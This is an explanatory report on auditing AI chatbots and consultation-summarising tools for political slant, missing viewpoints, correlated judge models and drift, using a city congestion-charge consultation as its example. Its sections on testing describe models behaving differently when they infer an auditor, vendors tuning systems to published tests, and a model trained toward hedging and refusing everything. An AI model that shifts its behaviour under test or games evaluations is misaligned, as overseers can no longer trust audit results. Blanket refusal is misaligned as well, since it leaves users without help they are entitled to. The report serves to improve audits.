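### When several models agree

An auditor without an outside standard might compare chatbot B with other companies' models. If three competitors score 4, 5 and 6, chatbot B looks normal. This comparison can reveal an unusual model, but not a slant that all the models share.

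Slants shared across models seem to be common. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, and all nine leaned the same way on eight of those issues. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues tested 11 models from five countries on 14 topics in 16 languages. A judge model classified 14.5% of paired requests as unevenly treated. The uneven treatment was most common on gender, immigration and climate change, and it favoured the same side in all 11 models. A council that switched from one of these models to another would probably have kept the slant.

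Models may also agree because they are all correct. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) looked for a way to distinguish shared errors from shared correct answers without knowing the right answers. They gave 15 models pairs of opposite claims, only one of which was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers.

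Using models from different families barely reduced shared errors. In tests based on models' internal activity rather than their text, two models from different families both accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time. For two models from the same family, the figure was 9.8% with one method of reading the activity and 8.4% with another.

Closing this gap requires evidence other than more tests of the same kind, such as a review of the research for factual questions, or ratings by supporters and opponents for questions of value. The result can then be no more reliable than that evidence.

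### Opposite slants that cancel out

An auditor who does have an outside standard can still lose a slant by averaging. In this invented example, negative scores favour the left and positive ones the right:

| Issue | Average slant |
|---|---|
| Rent control | −4 |
| Congestion charge | −3 |
| Police patrols | +3 |
| Council tax | +4 |
| All four issues | 0 |

A resident who asks about rent control gets a clearly left-leaning answer, and the zero in the bottom row is no help to them.

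A slant can also cancel out in the score because the scale measures the wrong thing. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss referendums to nine models. Two voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. A left-right scale counts rejecting a progressive proposal as conservative and rejecting a conservative one as progressive, so these models could score near zero despite their slant against change. That slant matters a great deal to a council consulting on a change.

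Languages show the same pattern. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its own arguments for and against a proposal. The language of the request alone explained 1% of the variation in these positions, while the combination of language and topic explained 6.4%. The language of a request can therefore have little effect on average and still shift the texts in opposite directions on different topics.

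Auditors can close this gap with the evidence they already have by reporting each issue separately and using more than one scale. An auditor who wants a single figure can average the sizes of the slants, ignoring their direction, which gives 3.5 in the table. Chance variation makes this figure positive even for a chatbot with no slant on any issue. With ten answers per issue and a standard deviation of 2, such a chatbot would score about 0.5.

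### Options that never appear

Coders can only mark a consideration as missing if it is in their codebook. If no answer mentions free buses and nobody on the audit team thinks of them, every answer can get full marks for completeness.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, drew their list of viewpoints from the public instead of writing it themselves. They asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions on three questions each, from a set of 60, and to vote on what others had written. Software then grouped people who had voted alike. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their view, and an answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

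The eight models covered about 39% of viewpoints on average, and 69% were covered by at least one of them. A resident who consulted all eight chatbots could still miss nearly a third of the views that other people hold. This gap probably overstates how much the answers left out, because an answer can mention a view without its holders feeling mostly represented.

The researchers also compared these results with American readers' earlier judgements of how slanted the same models were. Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a bland answer from the middle offends nobody while leaving out the views of everyone who isn't in the middle.

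Spangher and colleagues' study of comments on US regulations shows which kinds of argument models can leave out. About three-quarters of labour unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same subject, most models agreed with unions less often than with any other kind of commenter. Telling models to write as a particular kind of commenter changed which side they took more than which arguments they made. A council therefore can't assume that asking its chatbot to "think like a bus driver" will produce the arguments bus drivers would make.

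A better check is to have opposed groups list the considerations separately before anyone reads the answers. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many considerations both groups missed, by a method ecologists developed for counting animals. If supporters list 20 considerations, opponents list 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The lists contain 25 between them, so about five are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to overlook the same obscure points, and too high if each lists only what helps its own side.

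The auditor should also ask the chatbot directly about anything it never raises. If it explains free buses well when asked, the council can probably fix the omission with an instruction. Other omissions may be harder to fix. In *POW* (2025), a study of the range of political views that models will express, most models seemed unable or unwilling to put forward certain positions, including those of the authoritarian left.

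A longer list of viewpoints isn't always better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can raise its coverage by producing views that nobody supports. It also points out that the result depends on who proposes the viewpoints and who judges them reasonable.

Unasked questions are harder to find than missing answers. Chatbot logs show what residents asked, but a resident who has never heard that other cities give refunds to carers won't ask about refunds. Lists of considerations from opposed groups fill much of this gap, but no known method can reveal a consideration that nobody has thought of.

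### Judges that share the model's assumptions

A judge model trained on much the same text as the chatbot may share its assumptions about what is normal. If so, it will give a high score for balance to an answer that treats a congestion charge as a traffic measure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judge models give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

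Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 items. In the main set, each item asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, then:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

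In the main set, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Judging political slant is a different task, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

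A large panel can also make a biased result look precise. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces random noise to 29% of a single evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The confidence interval therefore narrows around a figure that is nearly as biased as a single evaluator's.

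Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a substitution. If every judge scores an answer's slant at +1, the true slant may be +1, or it may be +3 with every judge scoring it 2 points too low. The scores are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish them.

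*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models, chosen for their different political leanings, to score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response. The judges agreed closely across the study (kappa between 0.84 and 0.91), but they did not place the balanced response at the centre of the scale. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* took a similar precaution, using judges with different political and regional leanings.

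The choice of judge can also decide whether a system passes. The three judges that Amayuelas and colleagues tried rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs as even-handed, so with a pass mark of 95%, the system would have passed with one judge and failed with another. The judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side the answers favoured, so those findings are more reliable than the percentage.

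Human ratings can largely close this gap, and an auditor may not need many. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated 20 judges with the same bias and combined their scores with 100 or 400 human labels. The combined estimates were usually about as accurate as they were with unbiased judges. The error grew when the judges were nearly identical and what they measured had little to do with what people cared about. In the worst case with 400 labels, it was about twice its usual size.

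The choice of human raters matters too. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers from the researchers' own lab rated 100 responses. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the judge models' ratings, which therefore accounted for about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' averages. A council should recruit supporters and opponents of the charge rather than colleagues, and compare each group's ratings with the judge model's. This check will not reveal a fault that both groups and the judge model overlook.

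### What 500 clean answers prove

An auditor who checks 500 answers and finds no fault hasn't shown that the fault rate is zero. If a share p of all answers are faulty, the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p) to the power of n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3 ÷ n for large samples:

| Answers checked, all clean | Highest plausible fault rate | Faulty answers in a million queries |
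|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A chatbot that gives 500 clean answers in an audit could still give up to about 6,000 faulty ones in a million queries, though the true number may be zero.

Small samples easily miss rare faults. If outright endorsements are as rare as in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit (2 in 576 answers), an auditor who checks 100 answers will find none about 70% of the time.

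The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and they often aren't. An auditor might reach 500 by asking 50 questions ten times each. If a question that gets one faulty answer tends to get more, the repeats add little information. Kohli's formula gives a rough correction. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 91, independent ones. The limit rises to about 3%, or more than 30,000 faulty answers in a million.

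The limit also applies only to the kinds of query in the sample. If one resident in a hundred asks about working at night, a random sample of 500 answers will include about five on that subject. All five could be free of faults even if nearly half of such answers were faulty. Reporting only common themes, as with Consult's 5% cut-off, can similarly hide problems with rare ones.

Audit results in one language don't transfer to another. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language accounted for 62% of the variation that language, topic and model could explain, and the model for 12%. Most of the language effect depended on the topic, so it isn't enough to test every topic in English and a single topic in the other languages. Some of the effect may come from the wording of the translations, which were the same for all the models.

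More testing closes this gap for any issue, language or group that the auditor can name, but the number of answers needed rises quickly. Twenty issues, ten languages and five types of user make 1,000 combinations. To bring the limit down to 1% for each, the auditor would need about 300 clean answers per combination, or 300,000 in all. Most councils will have to judge where a fault would do the most harm and test there.

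### When a test doesn't resemble real use

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, or under a rare condition that the auditor never tried. Recent evidence suggests that models at least form an impression of who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and asked them to describe the likely asker. 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

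The models' answers also changed with how the asker identified themselves. When the asker gave no introduction, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect, and claiming to be an academic auditor had almost none. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assumed an academic was asking and expected that person to want a left-leaning answer. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a model's account of its own expectations may not reflect what determines its answers.

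A questionnaire score may therefore be a poor guide to what residents read, although none of this shows that models deliberately hide anything from auditors. Requests copied from real logs, with the spelling mistakes left in, are harder to recognise as a test. Answers from residents' own accounts are better still, and they also avoid the differences between the developer interface and the product. Such field data largely removes the difference between test results and what residents read in ordinary use. No known method can guarantee that an auditor will find a fault that appears only under a condition so rare that it occurs in neither the tests nor the field data.

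Most audits also differ from real use in that they score a single answer rather than a long conversation. If a chatbot's answers move 0.2 points towards the user's opinion with each reply, the shift is too small to notice in the first answer but reaches 4 points by the twentieth. The average slant across users stays at zero throughout if half of them support the charge and half oppose it.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that, in debates with several turns, models' willingness to adopt a user's position depended on the user's political orientation, even when the user's stance was varied separately. An auditor can test for drift by running scripted users from both sides and scoring the first, tenth and twentieth answers. More testing will reveal common patterns, but it can't cover every conversation. If a user chooses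 among three replies at each of 20 turns, there are about 3.5 billion possible conversations.

### Changes after the test date

A passing result describes the system on the day of the test. The company may later update the model, the council may edit the chatbot's instructions, and new documents may enter the collection it retrieves sources from. In the study of political debates, further training on different political material could substantially change which users' positions the models were most willing to adopt.

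Repeating a fixed set of questions every month is a reasonable check, but a change that happens at a random time between two tests goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. A chatbot that answers 2,000 questions a day would give 30,000 answers in that time. Small changes can go undetected for longer. With 50 answers per test and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of 0.4, so a shift of less than about 0.8 points could be mistaken for chance. The auditor should compare each result with the original one as well as the previous month's, because a slow drift may never produce a large change in any single month.

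The council can close this gap by testing the system for as long as it is in use. A contract that requires the vendor to announce changes would let the council test them straight away.

### People who are missing from the record

Checks on consultation summaries compare the summary with the responses, so they can't detect missing responses. Suppose 1,000 residents start a form with an AI writing assistant, and 600 of them support the charge. The assistant keeps steering people towards exemptions and prices, which annoys those who want no charge. If a tenth of supporters and half of opponents give up, 540 supporters and 200 opponents finish. An accurate summary of their responses will report 73% support, although only 60% of the residents who started the form supported the charge.

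Audits can also exclude participants. Mahajan's analysis of the Canadian consultation left out French responses and very short ones, so it can't be used to judge how well the official summaries represented those respondents. Leaving out the French responses is a serious omission in a country with two official languages.

Other evidence can close part of this gap. The council can check where people abandoned the form, and whether those who had already said they opposed the charge left more often. It can also compare respondents with census figures and interview a random sample of residents by phone or in person. Some people will refuse the interview too, and nobody can be sure what they think.

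### Effects on later debate

The most important effects may appear long after the audit. If a chatbot describes the charge as a traffic measure for two years, local newspapers and candidates may start to describe it that way too, and residents who have never used the chatbot will pick up the framing from them.

Agencies sometimes copy wording from public comments into regulations. Spangher and colleagues matched comments with the parts of US regulations that agencies had changed or added after a consultation. Agencies had taken wording directly from 11% of the comments matched to changed provisions and 26% of those matched to added ones. A language model identified these cases, and human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample. If many commenters use the same assistant, one of its phrases could end up in a regulation. The researchers did not check whether any of the adopted comments were written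 by AI, so nobody knows how often this has happened.

A council could introduce its chatbot in some districts a year before others, then compare the arguments in letters, meetings and local news. The comparison would be informative, but it would understate the chatbot's effect on debate because people in different districts read the same newspapers and talk to each other. The results would also come too late to prevent that effect in the first districts. No known test can measure a system's influence on public debate before people have used it.

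### Tuning to the test

Publishing a pass mark tells vendors what to aim for, and reaching it may not take much work. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained a small open-weight model from Alibaba to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. They used roughly 500 prompts for each of two measures:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Best other model |
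|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rhetoric about both sides | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Substantive help for both sides | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |

After tuning, the model outperformed every leading model in the comparison. Some of the improvement was real, because it carried over to tests that the researchers had not used in training, and they scored the results with a different judge from the one used in training. Tuning to a good test can therefore improve a system.

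A vendor may improve the score without improving the answers. Phan and colleagues found that training for similar rhetoric alone pushed the model towards hedging and refusing everything, which is balanced but useless. They therefore combined the two measures, but the combination still has limits. For the measure of rhetoric, the training judge compared each answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning text written by Google's Gemini, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. Including a consideration missing from both texts would not increase the model's reward.

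Vendors can also pass by trying repeatedly. A system that has a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested and see all the results.

This report has no direct evidence that a vendor has tuned a product to a government's pass mark, but vendors have an obvious incentive to do so, and it would take little effort. A council can check for this by publishing its standard and method but keeping some of the questions secret, and replacing those after each round. If a chatbot passes 97% of 500 published questions but only 90% of 500 secret ones of similar difficulty, the gap is more than four times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

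Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for residents to check the audit, so the council should publish each set of questions after replacing it. Secrecy also doesn't help if a vendor has learned what kinds of answers a particular judge model scores highly, because that model will score the same kinds of answers highly on new questions. Human raters and field data are harder to tune for, as long as the vendor doesn't choose the raters.

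## Correcting faults and reporting results

Suppose a city consults residents on a congestion charge and receives 4,000 responses. Software sorts them into themes and writes a 20-sentence summary for councillors. An auditor has two people label 400 randomly chosen responses without seeing the software's labels, and finds two faults. The software's list of themes leaves out night buses, although the two people found that concern in 32 of the 400 responses. The software also picked up 88% of the points made by supporters of the charge, but only 80% of those made by opponents.

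### Is the fault large enough to act on?

The 32 responses are 8% of the sample, which suggests a total of about 320 among the 4,000 responses, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 220 to 420. Before the audit, the city had written down that any concern shared by at least 200 people (4,000 divided by 20 sentences) deserves a sentence. The whole interval is above 200, so the summary fails.

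The other fault is less clear. The gap between supporters and opponents is 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 14, and the city had set a limit of 5. The software almost certainly treats the two sides differently, but the auditor can't tell whether the difference exceeds the limit. Labelling more responses would narrow the interval, but if the correction is easy to make, the city may as well make it straight away.

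A fault also matters more if it could change the decision. Councillors choosing which drivers to exempt, for example, need to hear about night workers. Faults in a chatbot are more urgent than faults in a summary, because residents keep reading the chatbot's answers every day, while the council can hold back the summary until it is corrected.

### Where to act

The auditor next has to find the step that caused the fault. One way is to follow the 32 night-bus responses through the software.

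The UK government's public record of its consultation tool, *Consult* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), shows several steps where faults could arise. The software first classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then proposes topics, merges similar ones, and rewords any that take a side so that they sound neutral. Merging could absorb night buses into "public transport", and rewording could turn a complaint that the council has already made up its mind into "decision-making". An official can split a merged topic in a minute, but changing how the software rewords topics means rewriting its instructions and testing everything again.

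### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | Tone, emphasis and named omissions | A full retest | Mixed |
| Use several models | The range of arguments | More text to read and combine | Wider coverage, but the models can share a slant |
| Show rival summaries side by side | What readers can notice | Officials' time | Indirect: readers saw slants when comparing chatbot answers |
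| Quote participants directly | How far the model can reword them | Extracts are harder to read | Better coverage at the same length in one consultation |
| Have people draft the theme list | Which concerns the software can count | A day or two of staff time | Indirect: people found themes that software missed |
| Let participants check their labels | Errors about individuals | Contact details and replies to handle | A proposal without trial data |
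| Keep AI out of the step | All of the model's influence there | The most staff time | Certain to remove the model's errors, but people make their own |

Rewriting the instructions is the obvious first fix to try, but the results are hard to predict. Asking for neutrality made answers look less slanted to American readers, but asking models to treat speakers equally or to preserve writers' views had no clear effect. When xAI made changes to Grok, some answers moved in the opposite direction from the rest. An instruction to mention night buses will probably work because anyone can check whether the answer mentions them, but it is much harder to check whether an answer follows an instruction to "be balanced".

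Using several models helps with omissions. In *Argument Collapse*, five models together covered far more of people's arguments than any one of them did. But adding models doesn't help with a slant they all share. Their answers also have to be combined, and if a sixth model does that, it can drop the same arguments again.

The city could avoid the combining step by having supporters and opponents of the charge each instruct a model to summarise the responses, then printing the rival summaries side by side. The American readers who noticed slants were comparing answers in this way, but they had no decision to make, so that study can't show whether councillors would make better decisions with rival summaries.

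Direct quotation improved coverage in Mahajan's later test on the Canadian consultation. But choosing the quotations is also a form of framing, since one furious letter can change how readers see a whole theme. Picking quotations at random within each theme reduces that risk.

The most direct remedy for a missing theme is to have a person draft the list. The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, missed a quarter of the themes people had found. The Alan Turing Institute, which helped build it, says that with human review the chance of finding all the main themes "approaches 100%", according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. But those reviewers start from CAT's own list. An official could provide a proper comparison by reading 300 random responses and listing the themes before seeing CAT's list.

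For a consultation of this size, it can be practical to keep AI out of a step altogether. In a test that DSIT describes, two people each took six hours to label a sample of 600 responses, which the software labelled in three minutes. At that pace, one person could label 4,000 responses in about 40 hours. Human labels aren't a perfect standard either, since the two labellers agreed on only 62% of themes and made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases.

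The savings matter more for larger consultations. *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult took about two hours to group responses into themes for a water industry review that drew more than 50,000 responses. At the same pace as before, one person would need about 500 hours.

### When human review is a real check

Public bodies often reassure people that a human checks the software's output. This check is most useful when the reviewer labels a random sample before seeing the software's labels. A reviewer who starts from the software's labels may just accept them, as the CAT evaluation suggests.

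DSIT's test was closer to a real check. Two policy advisers labelled responses to three questions, and a senior adviser decided the right answers. The software chose the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. This result was worse than the one in Consult's later evaluation, in which reviewers edited the software's labels. The two evaluations used different measures, so only the general pattern is comparable.

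*AI and Code Framing*, a guide from the Consultation Institute, which sells advice on consultations, recommends comparing a random 10% of the software's labels with the original responses and marking each as accurate, marginal or wrong. This will catch wrong labels but can easily overlook missing ones. If a response mentions both cost and night buses and the software has labelled it only "cost", a checker may mark the label accurate. Having checkers write down their own labels before they see the software's would solve this with little extra work.

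English councils now face this choice. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed a tool called PlanAI to summarise comments on local plans. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), reports that the tool cut the work from 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes in an initial trial. Five more planning authorities began testing it early in 2026, and their officers reviewed its summaries to check that they captured the responses (MHCLG, *Stress testing an AI tool*, 2026). Some of the consultations were old ones that staff had already summarised by hand. These provide a better test because the software can't have influenced the earlier summaries.

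A city can also test its reviewers by planting errors. If the auditor adds 20 wrong labels and the reviewers remove six, they are catching about 30%. If they also remove 60 of the software's own mistakes, the software probably made about 200, assuming the planted errors are about as easy to spot as the real ones.

### Retesting

The city adds a night-bus theme, reruns the labelling, and has an official hand-label every response that the software left without a theme. The auditor should then draw a new sample, because testing on the original 400 would show only that the city had fixed the examples it already knew about.

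In a second sample of 400, the coders find 30 responses about night buses, and the software has labelled 27 of them correctly (90%, with an interval from 74% to 97%). The gap between supporters and opponents has fallen to 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. These results are encouraging, but the city should report that the gap could still be as large as it was originally.

The retest should also repeat the checks the software passed the first time, because a correction can cause new faults. For example, after a new theme is added, the software might put responses there that it used to count under "cost".

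### What to publish

A short report is enough if it lets a stranger repeat the test and disagree with the verdict. The city's could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Sorting software 2.3, with the name and version of its language model. Tested 3–14 March, corrected 20 March, retested 24–28 March |
| Exact inputs | 4,000 answers to "What do you think of the proposed charge?", the software's full instructions, and the theme list before and after officials edited it |
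| Standard | Space in proportion to what participants said: one sentence for any concern shared by 200 people, and a gap of no more than 5 points between the two sides |
| Coding rules | Two coders from outside the transport department, working separately and without seeing the software's labels. Published codebook of 24 themes, with room to add more |
| Baseline | Average F1 of 0.78 between the two coders, and 0.74 between the software and the coders |
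| Results and uncertainty | Night buses missing (220 to 420 responses). Opponents' points found less often (gap of 2 to 14 points) |
| Retest | Night buses found in 27 of 30 cases. Gap now between −4 and 8 points |
| Groups and issues not tested | 130 responses in languages other than English, differences by age or disability, and the city's chatbot |
| Known gaps | People who gave up on the form. Concerns raised by fewer than about 30 people, which a sample of 400 could easily miss |

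Publishing the standard matters because other people may prefer a different one. If the summary had ten sentences instead of 20, a concern would need 400 supporters to get a sentence, and the night buses would probably have too few. A resident could also use these figures to argue that any safety concern deserves a mention, however few people raise it.

The Consultation Institute would go further and have officials record which responses support each claim in the summary and who checked it. Councillors could then trace "many residents worry about night buses" to the original letters. The city should remove personal details before publishing any of this, since a complaint about a 4 a.m. shift at a named bakery could identify its author.

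### Who can object

The Consult record states that "no appeals process exists" because the software makes no decisions. People who want to challenge how a department handled their response have to use that department's usual procedure. But a resident whose concern is missing from the theme list is still disadvantaged, and is unlikely to find out.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests showing participants how the system categorised their input and letting them flag mistakes. The city could email every respondent their labels and the draft summary two weeks before councillors vote. If 60 people object and 45 of them mention night buses, the city can tell without an auditor that night buses are the missing theme.

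Objections are useful for finding faults but poor for estimating how common they are, because the people who reply won't be typical. Silence doesn't mean approval either, because many respondents will never open the email, and writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments often preferred AI text that misstated how strongly they felt. Somebody outside the team that proposed the charge should rule on the objections before the vote.

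### What the rules require

In the UK, a transparency record like the one for Consult is compulsory only for central government. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) explicitly covers language models that summarise consultation submissions for decision-makers, but only recommends records for other public bodies, such as city councils. Enforcement is light, because a department that seeks spending approval without meeting the ATRS commitment has to explain why but isn't automatically refused, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

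The government had published 125 records by about April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). These records can go out of date. Consult's, for example, still describes the tool as "pre-deployment", although officials had used it on the water review by October 2025. The record covers performance and risks but has no field for the standard of fair presentation or for themes that officials removed.

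The duty to consult fairly does apply to councils. The Consultation Institute explains that the Gunning principles, set out in a 1985 case and confirmed by the Supreme Court in *Moseley* in 2014, require decision-makers to take responses conscientiously into account. It is unsettled how much of the reading can be left to software. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about how to use AI and still ensure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered".

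Of the rules here, *Moseley* also comes closest to addressing framing. The court ruled against Haringey council because its consultation material implied there was no alternative to cutting help with council tax. A consultation chatbot that never mentioned the alternatives to a charge might face a similar objection, although the case concerned the council's own documents.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms*, 2024). On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission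 designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. The designation also brings independent audits and gives approved researchers a right to request data. It is unclear whether the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. The law sets no standard for a fair answer, so OpenAI will largely define the problem itself. A council's own chatbot is far below the designation threshold of 45 million monthly users.

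Most of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in May postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in its Annex III to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament Research's *AI Act*). As enacted in 2024, that list included systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. A consultation isn't an election, a referendum or a vote, and a chatbot that slants its answers by accident isn't intended to influence anyone. The Act as enacted also requires public bodies to disclose when AI wrote text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so even a weak review might remove the duty.

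US procurement guidance comes closest to regulating slant because it requires ideological neutrality, but it applies to federal agencies, not cities. It will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. Agencies must give their own staff a way to report biased answers, but the guidance doesn't require one for the public. They must also make the required documents a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Will reports that the General Services Administration's contract clause is in force as a departure from the normal purchasing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking. Its wording may therefore change again.

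None of these rules specifies which considerations an answer or summary must include. A city that wants such a rule has to write it into its own contract.

### Who should do the audit

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that a government can't leave testing to companies that benefit from the results, partly because they can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, and all of them wanted independent evaluations. Hickok's organisation campaigns for such evaluations, but the companies still have a conflict of interest.

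On the other hand, developers know things that outsiders don't, such as how they trained the model and what its hidden instructions are. The federal guidance tells agencies to avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data. An outside auditor may therefore find a slant and never learn its cause, while the developer could find and fix the cause quickly. A developer's test is also valuable if outsiders can rerun it.

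If the city audits the system itself, it has reasons to prefer a passing result, because it chose the software, wrote the questions and may want the charge to go ahead. Weinberg adds that public bodies routinely waive their rights to audit such systems or exercise those rights poorly. But city staff will recognise that "the 38" is a bus route, and they already have lawful access to the responses. For 4,000 responses, an outside audit could also cost more than labelling them all by hand. Outsiders have interests too, especially if they sell related services or hope the city will hire them again.

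Independence probably matters more for some tasks than for others. City staff can label responses and the vendor can run the software without much risk, as long as someone with no stake in the charge approves the standard, draws the sample and can publish the results without permission. Neighbouring councils could fill this role for each other. The authorities testing PlanAI already use the same tool, so they could start by exchanging samples.
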